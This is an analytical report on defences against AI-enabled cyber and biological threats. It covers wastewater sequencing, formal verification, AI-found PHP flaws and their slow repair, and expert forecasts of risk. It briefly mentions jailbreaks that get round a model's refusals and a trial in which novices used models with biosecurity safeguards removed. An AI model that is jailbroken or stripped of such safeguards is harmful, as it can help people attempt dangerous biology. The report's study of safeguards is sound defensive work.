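Ordinary tests look for a pathogen chosen in advance. *Untargeted sequencing* reads the genetic material in a sample without choosing a target, so it could detect a new virus before doctors knew to test for it. Sequencing sewage makes it possible to monitor a whole city without anyone visiting a clinic.

Human viruses are hard to detect in sewage because they make up a tiny part of its genetic material. If a virus supplies a share *f* of the fragments in a sample and a laboratory reads *N* fragments, it can expect *Nf* of them to come from the virus. If the laboratory reads a billion fragments, a virus that supplies one in 100 million would appear about ten times. If the virus supplies only one in a billion, the laboratory can expect to see one fragment and has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none.

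*Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* found in 2023 that untargeted sequencing was not sensitive enough to follow human viruses in detail. Concentrating the genetic material of respiratory viruses before sequencing it worked much better, but people must decide in advance which viruses to look for.

CASPER, an American network, makes up for the low sensitivity by sequencing much more material. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* reports on 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025, with about a billion read pairs per sample. The results followed the trends in standard sewage tests and clinical data for COVID-19, influenza A and RSV, another common respiratory virus. They also tracked the rise and fall of COVID-19 variants.

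This shows that the method can follow known viruses that are already widespread, but not how early it would detect a new one. A better test would release a known amount of something harmless and measure how long the network takes to detect it. *Metagenomic analysis of sewage for surveillance of bacterial pathogens* (Kohle, Petersen and colleagues, 2024) used this design in Denmark, flushing ten trillion harmless bacteria down a toilet in an area of 36,000 people and sampling the sewage for seven hours. A similar release in a large city, spread over weeks, would imitate an outbreak more closely.

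CASPER's sites serve 13 million people, about 4 per cent of the US population. If every site operated for the full two years, its 1,206 samples average one per site every 16 days, though some sites probably started later and sampled more often. An outbreak that doubles every four days would grow sixteenfold in that time. More frequent sampling would shorten the gap, but each extra sample means another billion readings to pay for and analyse. The extra samples would also help only if health officials were ready to act on an unfamiliar signal.

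### How the defences compare

The delays in the last column are rough estimates, assuming steady funding and no unexpected safety problem.

| Defence | Measured effect | Dependence on AI | Likely delay before wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous search for flaws, with repair | 54 of 63 planted flaws found and 43 repaired | Uses existing language models; fuzzing alone found 34 | 1 to 3 years for large projects, longer for small ones |
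| AI-written repairs of known flaws | 59% to 71% correct in two tests of the best agents | Uses existing models; stronger ones do better | Short if experts review each repair, unknown without review |
| Updated DNA screening | 97% of the most dangerous altered sequences caught | Needs protein-design software for testing, but no frontier AI | Already in use at some suppliers; several years to cover the rest |
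| Far-UVC lamps | 88% and 31% fewer hospital-treated infections in two homes, not randomised | None | 5 to 10 years |
| Conventional ultraviolet lamps | 9% fewer respiratory infections in a randomised trial | None | Lamps are available, but the small benefit discourages wide use |
| Untargeted sequencing of sewage | Followed known viruses; early warning not yet measured | None | 2 to 5 years |

Defences that use AI have the shortest delays because anyone can copy software, whereas builders must install lamps room by room. But people still have to run the software and act on its results.

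### Scale and attackers who adapt

A defence can work well in a test and still protect few people. The competition systems repaired 68 per cent of the planted flaws. If organisations finished installing those repairs at the 26 per cent rate that Verizon found for flaws already under attack, about 18 per cent of the planted flaws would be closed in practice. The two percentages describe different sets of flaws, so the calculation is only an illustration.

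The same applies to lamps. Suppose that each infected person passes a virus to two others, that half of all infections happen in rooms with lamps, and that the lamps prevent half of those. Each person would then infect 1.5 others. The outbreak would keep growing, but after ten rounds of infection each original case would have led to about 58 new cases in the latest round instead of 1,024. A moderately effective defence can therefore give other measures a lot more time to work, but only if it is installed in enough of the places where people infect one another.

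Attackers can look for whatever the defence misses, such as the 20 planted flaws that nobody repaired. In *PatchBench*, the best agent's repairs stopped the original attack in 97.2 per cent of tasks but passed further security tests in only 81.7 per cent, so an attacker who varied the method might get past some repairs that seemed sound. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future competitions could have systems attack one another's repairs, which would measure this weakness directly.

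The 97 per cent detection rate for DNA screening applies only to suppliers that use the updated software. Someone intending harm could look for a supplier that doesn't screen at all, so extending ordinary screening to those suppliers may reduce risk more than raising the best suppliers' detection rate from 97 to 99 per cent. A legislature could make screening mandatory without any advance in AI.

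## Case reports of defensive programmes and AI-assisted defence

Following projects from first funding to everyday use gives an idea of how long a defence takes to mature, especially when the plans changed along the way. Controlled tests cannot show this because they measure a defence at only one moment.

### Which technologies to speed up

Someone first has to decide which projects to fund. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a useful technology, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, he wanted defences against molecular nanotechnology in use before many independent powers could attack with it.

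Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar proposal, which he called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure operating systems. He cares more than Bostrom about who controls the defences, and prefers those that people can use without giving more power to a central authority.

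In a follow-up essay of January 2025, Buterin suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give society time to prepare. He thought a year of emergency effort could achieve more than decades of complacency, which implies that a halt would achieve much less if people relaxed once it began.

The usual objection to both proposals is that many tools serve attack and defence equally well. The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge find flaws so that developers can repair them, but an attacker could use them just to find the flaws. One way to sort such tools is by how much an attacker would gain from a copy. An ultraviolet lamp or a vaccine recipe would be of little use, but a flaw-finding system may be as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Tools like that protect people mainly if defenders get them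 first, so their defensive value depends on the adaptation buffer.

A tool that attackers and defenders both have can still favour defenders in the long run, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, expects AI to expose more long-lived flaws but thinks "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". He will be right only if programmers add new flaws more slowly than AI removes old ones.

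### A kernel with a proof

The best-documented defence that does not also help attackers is seL4, a *kernel* that researchers at the Australian institute NICTA built in the 2000s. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system. It controls each program's access to memory and hardware, so an attacker who takes it over controls the rest of the machine.

The researchers protected seL4 by *formal verification*, mathematically proving that a program does what its designers intended. Ordinary testing runs a program on a sample of inputs. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, far more than anyone could try, but a proof can cover them all, as school algebra proves that (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² for every number. The engineers write an exact description of permitted behaviour, called the specification. They then prove that the code can never do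 anything the specification forbids, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in their 2009 paper *seL4* how much work it took to build and verify a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and 11 into seL4 itself. The researchers expected that a team with those tools could verify a similar kernel in 6 person-years, which would cut the seL4-specific effort by almost half through better tools and practice, without any help from AI.

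Such a proof still took far too much work for most software. At a rate of 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, a system of 10 million lines would need more than 12,000 person-years. The true figure would probably be higher, because large programs have more interactions between their parts. Klein and colleagues also assumed that the processor worked correctly, and their proof did not rule out attackers learning secrets from how long operations take. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre attacks, which do this on most modern processors. New discoveries can therefore weaken even a proven defence, although the proof remains correct.

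### From the laboratory to a helicopter

DARPA took the method further in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. It followed demonstrations in 2010 and 2011 in which university researchers took over an ordinary car's computers. Kathleen Fisher, who has run ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, since February 2026, created the programme, according to the agency's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026).

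HACMS teams worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They verified only some of the software. On the helicopter, they used seL4 to divide the computer into sealed compartments so that a break-in to the camera software, for instance, would not reach the flight controls. Kevin Hartnett reported in *Quanta Magazine* in 2016 that professional hackers, who had taken over the original system, failed to seize control of the new one despite having six weeks and more access than a real attacker could expect.

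This was six years after the proof and about a decade after the work on seL4 began. Adoption in ordinary products took longer. The Chinese carmaker NIO announced an operating system based on seL4 in 2023, fourteen years after the proof. In that time, manufacturers needed a reason to rebuild systems that already sold well and engineers who knew how to do it, but they did not need a scientific advance.

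The work on seL4 and HACMS easily passes the standstill test, but it shows how slow a calendar-time gain can be. If such work takes ten years to mature and the adaptation buffer is six months, a government would have to start nine and a half years before the danger appeared.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme under the mathematician David Dalrymple, to apply similar mathematics to AI. He wanted AI to manage systems such as power grids without anyone having to trust the AI. Engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. The AI would then propose a plan for running the grid, with a proof that the chance of breaking the specification was below some limit. A separate checker would reject any plan without a valid proof.

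Verifying a power grid is much harder than verifying a kernel, whose specification describes a machine that people designed. A grid also depends on weather, worn equipment and customers, so the guarantee is only as good as the model of these. If the model omits a kind of storm, such a storm could cause a blackout even if the proof is correct.

The programme changed direction within about two years. ARIA reports that it redirected parts of Safeguarded AI to strengthen the technical foundations and tools that future approaches will need. Speaking of ARIA's AI work in general, its chair, Matt Clifford, says the agency made revisions because its programmes had to match the extraordinary speed of progress in AI. The change may well have been sensible, but it moved the programme further from a finished product, so its maturation time cannot be measured yet.

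ARIA's accounts show a more ordinary source of delay. The agency spent £16.5 million on research and development in its second full year and £128.5 million in its third. By March 2026 it had active research agreements worth £514.1 million, four times that year's research spending. These figures cover all its programmes, from neurotechnology to climate measurement. They suggest that a defensive programme may need two or three years after its announcement to spend most of its money.

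Money and skilled help can also speed up research without AI. Fisher describes a team building equipment to observe the Arctic that had a field-ready battery prototype after three months. The traditional funding route could have taken up to four years. She credits the speed to an engineering firm that ARIA pays to support its researchers. The comparison is ARIA's own and rests on one prototype, but it shows that some of the long time a technology takes to mature can be spent waiting for funding and engineers.

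### What AI has shortened

Proofs suit AI unusually well because the checker rejects every mistake, however convincing the proof looks. People still have to write the specification, and the checker cannot detect that they specified the wrong thing. If AI removed nearly all the human work of writing proofs, the effort needed to produce a verified kernel would fall from 11 person-years towards the effort of designing it and deciding what it should do.

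AI may also remove the main obstacle to adopting memory-safe languages, the huge amount of old code, such as the C and C++ that Google left in Android. In 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside the browser, reported using AI to port 535,496 lines of Bun to Rust in 11 days. At that rate, porting 5 million lines, about as much code as all the Rust in Android, would take less than four months.

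The figures come from Sumner, and Bun is owned by Anthropic, which sells AI for writing software. They measure how fast the translation went, and it would take a separate study to show how much safer the result is. Rust lets programmers turn off some of its protections in marked sections, and a quick translation of old code may contain many such sections. Hasty translation can also introduce errors unrelated to memory. But even if careful review multiplied the time by twenty, the port would take about seven months, which is short for software of that size.

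Finding flaws has become faster too, but here repair has not kept up. When Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. It also said that maintainers had so far fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of what the model had found. The number of flaws found drew most of the attention, but users are protected only once a flaw is repaired. Anthropic's repair count was early, and some delay is deliberate because announcing a flaw before its repair is ready would help attackers.

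The developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, have given a later and more detailed account of such work. They used Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports of flaws and reproduce attacks. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that they published 15 numbered vulnerabilities between July and October 2026. They also had to deal with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, about seven for each published vulnerability. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports the developers as saying that a person makes every decision and works on every repair.

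### The PHP flaws

Two of those 15 vulnerabilities caused the website shutdowns of October 2026. Both are memory errors in PHP's core, which is written in C, and the PHP team's *News Archive* (2026) explains them. In the first, PHP runs out of memory while handling a request and stops with some internal data half-prepared, which the clean-up code may then treat as valid. In the second, PHP keeps using a record of an earlier request after releasing the memory that held it. In the worst case, an attacker can run commands on the server without a password.

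In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years, and a developer working through its findings noticed early signs of the first problem, which appeared when memory ran out. Nobody knew how to exploit it. The team considered several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to other people's extensions. The team also wanted its members to agree on a fix, and it had clearer problems to deal with. Work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, which pays many of the developers, has since called this a structural failure.

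The Foundation had few resources to do anything else. It has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). In spring 2026 it won a grant from Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes using the money to form a security team, recruit volunteers and scan PHP projects with AI models.

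On 30 July the security firm Calif began another audit at the Foundation's request, using OpenAI's tools. On 11 August Ryan Austin, a researcher at Calif, reported that the 2024 problem allowed an attacker to take over a server. OpenAI's researchers reported the same cause that day. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, reported another route of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more in September. The PHP team made repairing the problem its first priority on 11 August and published the repair on 21 October.

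| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First signs of the problem to a working attack | About 2 years |
| Start of the AI-assisted audit to a working attack | 12 days |
| Working attack to published repair | 71 days |
| Published repair to a quarter of the servers that reveal their version | About 6 days |
| Published repair to half of exposed servers | More than 4 weeks |

AI had the largest effect on the second interval, but people were also involved. Austin used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine the code and was at first unsure whether the model had made a mistake. He says in Fakti's *Dropped out of school at 13, he discovered a critical PHP vulnerability* (2026) that it took a person to understand what the AI had found. Daniel Card, a security consultant, says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human chose where to direct the model.

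The repair was due to be published on 22 October, but the flaws' reference numbers began to spread online on the 20th, so the PHP team brought the date forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack. Chainguard, a company that had received the repair early to prepare its own products, released them more than six hours before the agreed time, so attackers could study the change while most website owners were still waiting for it.

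Someone may have known about the flaws even earlier. Amazon runs decoy servers to observe attackers, and these recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the repair. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon could not establish how the attacker had learned of them. Several groups had found the same weakness independently within a few weeks, so another group could have found it too, but a leak is just as plausible because so many organisations knew about it.

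### Shutdowns and slow installation

The quickest defence in October was to disconnect. Britain's NCSC and the US National Security Agency told organisations that could not install the fix at once to take their systems offline. Britain shut down 32 government services, mostly as a precaution. Sites also went offline in Finland, the Netherlands and Japan, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice. The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026) also lists insurers, transport operators and a Pokémon sleep tracker among those that went offline. Some sites stayed down for longer because their owners had to wait for the right version of the fix and test it, as The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) explains.

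Disconnecting works immediately and needs no AI, but a society can tolerate it only for short periods. A few central firms offered a less drastic defence. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began blocking the known attacks about nine hours before the announcement, even for non-paying customers.

Installation was fast for two days and then slowed sharply. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted about 4.3 million upgrades a day on 22 and 23 October, but only about 346,000 in the 24 hours to the morning of 26 October. Nearly a week after the release, 11.2 million PHP services ran a repaired version and 32.5 million did not. By 19 November, more than half of some 50 million exposed servers were still unrepaired, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

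These counts probably overstate the danger. Some suppliers of Linux, the operating system on most web servers, repair old versions of PHP without changing the version number, so Censys counts protected machines as vulnerable. Around 60 million more services do not reveal their version.

Services on older versions of PHP were much less likely to have the repair. According to the breakdown of Censys figures in IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*, about 75 per cent of services on PHP 8.5, the newest version, had it after nearly a week, compared with just under half of those on 8.2 and 8.3. Some 24 million services ran versions so old that the PHP team no longer issues finished updates for them. The team published code changes for three old versions, but a website owner needs technical skill or a paid supplier to apply them.

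Replacing old software is slow, ordinary work that any organisation could have done before October and could do during a halt. It also has to be repeated, because each version eventually loses support. The PHP team will stop issuing security fixes for version 8.2 on 31 December 2026, so anyone who installs the October repair on that version and doesn't upgrade will soon be in the same position as the owners of those 24 million services.

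More than 100 days passed between the working attack and the repair of half the exposed servers. That fits inside a six-month adaptation buffer, but only because well-meaning researchers reported the flaw and nearly everyone kept quiet about it for ten weeks. If attackers had found it first and used it on a large scale, the PHP team would have started its 71 days of work with attacks already under way.

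The feared wave of break-ins had not come by mid-November. Three weeks after the repair, ITPro reported millions of attempts and only a handful of confirmed successes. A working attack requires knowing how the target's memory is arranged, which is hard to learn remotely without crashing the server. But SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits had an unpublished attack that its chief executive called "production-grade". Cybernews later reported that hackers with suspected links to China had entered a network affiliated with the US government, and that another firm had identified dozens of compromised firewalls. It is impossible to tell how much quick repairs and shutdowns limited the break-ins, and how much the difficulty of the attack did.

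### AI as a tool and as a spur

The PHP developers already had several possible repairs in 2024. In 2026, with more people and a demonstrated attack, they completed the repair in 71 days. AI helped them check reports and test their work, but it helped most by proving that the danger was real, which ended the argument over whether the repair was worth the disruption.

By the standstill test, the repair was a calendar-time gain that people had missed. An organisation with enough staff and a rule for settling such disagreements could have made the repair without AI. The PHP team has since changed its procedures so that difficult problems reach senior people sooner.

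Sagi Tzadik of Wiz told *WIRED* that the flaw had gone unrepaired because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) goes further, suggesting that the flaws might have remained harmless without AI. If so, AI created most of the danger it then helped to remove, and the 2024 decision was reasonable until stronger models made it obsolete. But the flaws may have been dangerous even without AI, since skilled people have turned many awkward memory errors into attacks without it. Either way, this is a reason to repair suspected flaws before anyone has shown how to use them.

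This one incident cannot show what would have happened without AI, because there is no otherwise identical project whose developers worked without it. Nobody knows how many flaws the audits missed, because PHP's total number of flaws is unknown, unlike that of the programs in the AI Cyber Challenge. The next regular release, in November, fixed 18 more numbered vulnerabilities in the newest version, some as dangerous as the first two, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*.

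Like the histories of regulators, these case reports favour successes, because people seldom write about verification projects that ran out of money or translations abandoned early on. Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell the tools. A single case can show that something is possible and roughly how long it took once, but estimating an average maturation time would require a list of projects compiled when they began, including those that later failed.

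OpenAI has proposed turning the improvised response to PHP into a standard procedure. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes its five stages. The software's maintainers confirm the flaw and prepare a repair, then warn the organisations that need time to get ready, bring in governments, tell a wider group, and help with installation after publication. In the first stage, frontier models try to find a way round the repair. This could catch some of the incomplete AI-written repairs that stricter tests have exposed. The rest of the procedure depends on trust and practice among people, who could rehearse it during a halt.

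The warnings are the weak point because each organisation that hears early might leak, even though it can also protect more people. The PHP team had two serious slips in one day. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long the secrecy should last and how widely to share the warnings, and it doesn't claim to have the answers.

### Britain's plans of October 2026

The British Budget of 28 October 2026 included several new defensive programmes besides the money for AISI. Eastern Eye lists them.

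| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Identify biological threats, including any that stronger AI might create |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65m | Prepare for priority pathogens |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Use AI agents to strengthen cyber defences |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV) | £70m | Use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
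| Model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200m | Support the biosecurity work |

The first four total £295 million. The PHP shutdowns came too late to have prompted them or AISI's new funding. The government said the package was needed to make infrastructure and public services resilient to cyber, biological and AI-enabled threats, The Straits Times reports. AI therefore motivated the whole package, but only some of the work depends on using it. Laboratories can watch for pathogens and companies can make countermeasures without a frontier model, whereas NERV and the Cyber Shield are supposed to run on AI.

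None of these programmes necessarily requires stronger AI. The researchers who found the PHP flaw already had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a vulnerability centre could spend years applying similar models to British software. If frontier development stopped, the centre would still have most of its work to do.

The credits are worth less than the same amount of cash because they pay only for the use of two companies' models, not for virologists or laboratory equipment, and the companies decide how much use each pound of credit buys. They also make the biosecurity work partly dependent on firms whose models another part of the same government is testing for danger. But the price of any given level of AI ability has been falling fast. If the credits do not expire soon, scientists who spend them gradually will get more from them than those who spend them quickly, even if the best models stop improving.

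OpenAI has made a larger offer of the same kind outside Britain's package. IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站* reports that the company promised $1 billion in subsidised AI access for organisations that run essential services but have few security staff. Subsidised access does not give these organisations more staff, and they often have too few to act on what a model finds.

NERV could have the same problem across a whole country. If it only finds weaknesses, it will add to the backlog at organisations that are already behind on fixes. It would do more good if some of the £70 million paid for engineers to install fixes and replace old systems. A reliable list of which public services run which software would also help, because many organisations struggled to find out whether they were exposed during the PHP emergency. Drawing up such a list takes a few months of dull work, which officials could have done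 at any time in the past twenty years.

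## What experts forecast about defences

Researchers can't directly measure how much a defence has lowered the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, but they can ask informed people to estimate it. Gan's model relies on judgements of this kind from one group, the AI Futures Project. A survey collects them from many people, so researchers can compare the answers with one another and sometimes with what happened later.

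### A survey on biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how well people predict events and runs surveys about AI. According to WISH Pittsburgh, it asked 68 people about the risk of a human-caused epidemic between December 2024 and February 2025. FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the details. Forty-six were experts in biology or biosecurity, and 59 per cent of these were experts in both. The other 22 were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments.

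Respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. FRI then asked how their answers would change if language models reached particular abilities by early 2026. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. In another, AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

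For the influenza scenario, FRI also asked respondents to assume two safeguards. Developers would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
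|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

By these figures, the safeguards cut the risk to a third and remove nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so lowering its yearly chance by 0.85 percentage points would save at least 850 lives a year on average.

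The saving could be much larger. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to model attacks by lone terrorists. If AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about 2 million deaths per epidemic, in which case FRI's safeguards would save about 17,000 lives a year. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave similar median ranges, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

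Neither safeguard requires stronger AI, so both pass the standstill test. But only DNA screening is a defence outside the model. The 0.4 per cent figure assumes both safeguards, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole fall to screening. A halt in frontier AI development would give legislators more time to pass a screening law, but a rule that keeps weights private would not remove models that people have already downloaded.

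### Why a conditional forecast is not a measured effect

A *conditional forecast* is an estimate of how likely an event is if some condition holds. In symbols, the 0.4 per cent is P(*E* | *C*, *S*), where *E* is the epidemic, *C* the AI capability and *S* the safeguards. The forecast without the safeguards condition, P(*E* | *C*), is 1.25 per cent. FRI's respondents imagined both situations, so the difference between the two figures is not a measured effect of the safeguards. Measuring an effect, as medical trials do, requires researchers to decide who gets the treatment and then count what happens.

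The situations respondents imagine may also differ in more than the safeguards. A respondent who assumes that every major economy has made DNA screening compulsory may picture governments that take biological weapons seriously and also spend more on vaccines and policing, so her low figure would partly reflect that spending. Or she might assume that governments would pass such laws only after an attack, which would raise her figure.

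Comparing medians can also mislead. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.1, 1.25 and 5 per cent without safeguards, and at 0.1, 0.4 and 5 per cent with them. The median falls by about two-thirds, even though two of the three experts think the safeguards make no difference.

Ten years without such an epidemic would be almost no evidence that the safeguards had worked. The chance of that happening is 88 per cent if the yearly risk is 1.25 per cent, and 96 per cent if it is 0.4 per cent. It would take a very long time to tell these two levels of risk apart by counting epidemics.

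A later survey offers a partial check on the capability forecasts. By April 2025, FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched top virologists on the test. If the experts' conditional forecast was right, the risk for 2028 should have been about 1.5 per cent. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that FRI put a similar question to 77 forecasters later that year, and their median was again 0.3 per cent. The new question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, so if anything the answers should have been slightly higher.

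The 77 were a different group, and some may not have known about o3's result. Still, the gap suggests that people's answers about a hypothetical, including the estimate with safeguards, are a poor guide to what they will think if it comes true.

### Forecasts from 2026

Few expert surveys cover defences. Most are about when AI will gain a given ability or how much harm it will do. There seems to be no published survey on when organisations will be able to repair software fast enough or when AI regulators will become competent.

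*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to a general estimate of what precautions could achieve. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, from disinformation to weapons. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 if current trends continued, but for only 5 if governments and companies adopted "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion.

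Even with mitigations, no risk fell to 5 per cent or below, and some fell only modestly. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* puts the risk of environmental harm at 17 per cent without mitigations and 12 per cent with them, a cut of about 30 per cent. MIT Sloan describes the mitigations only as cost-effective, reasonable interventions, so the experts may have had different measures in mind, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from regulators, software repairs or medical stockpiles.

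FRI also regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, executives, economists and superforecasters. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered one of its earlier questions for a second time. Between 19 May and 10 June, FRI asked the panel when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of this happening by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034, according to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

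Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI did not count this because the models had already been released. The government later delayed GPT-5.6, which came closer to what the question described, so the forecast dates may have been several years too late. But a government can block a release without being competent to judge it, and CAISI's test results apparently had little influence on the 2026 decisions.

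FRI asked some questions twice, once for a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and once for a world where it quickly matches or surpasses the best humans.

| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35bn | $50bn |
| The same in 2031 | $46bn | $70bn |
| AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
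| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Reported cybercrime losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts expect them to more than double by 2031 even if AI progresses slowly, which suggests little faith that cyber defences will catch up over time. They do expect growth to slow from about 27 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025 to about 14 per cent a year if AI progresses slowly, or 22 per cent if it progresses rapidly. But much of this crime is fraud, and better protection against fraud would not necessarily protect a power grid.

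In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They evidently think defences improve with time. The table doesn't isolate how much improvement they expect, because AI in the rapid scenario is also much more capable. A question about the same capabilities arriving on different dates would separate the two effects. Some respondents also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe on this scale could happen, in which case the defences would be a response to those disasters more than a result of having extra time.

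### How forecasters have done on AI progress

Most respondents to the biological survey thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but it did so within months. Other forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert on FRI's panel predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert appears to be "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out below the article that 33 per cent meant 5 problems out of 15, so this result alone is weak evidence.

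However, it fits a longer record, as FRI had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier tests. In spring 2026, FRI asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the research organisation METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

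An error of this kind makes defences look less urgent than they are. In early 2025, a health agency that trusted the median forecast for the virology test could have started work on a defence that takes five years to mature and expected to finish before AI reached that level. AI reached it that spring. If models with that ability became widely available half a year later, as they do in cyber, the public would be exposed for about four and a half years until the defence was ready.

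The same caution applies to the panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence, which FRI defined as AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. If it arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Given the record, governments would be safer planning for 2039 or earlier, because wasting some money on a defence finished too early is better than leaving people unprotected.

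Forecasters have also erred in the opposite direction. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models, some with biosecurity safeguards removed.

| Share of beginners who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
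|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were about equal in size, roughly five people succeeded without AI and four with it, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Active Site's researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. AI can therefore do well on a written virology test and still give a beginner little help in the lab, so in 2025 defenders probably had more time than o3's test score implied. That evidence will soon be out of date. After seeing the result, forecasters predicted that only 7 per cent of beginners with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030, but these forecasts could easily be too low, as earlier ones were.

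*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the paper on the trial, cites research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate how much any treatment will change people's results. A safeguard is also a treatment in this sense, so if the same tendency affected the biological survey, DNA screening and jailbreak protection would reduce the risk by less than the experts expected.

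### How far respondents disagree

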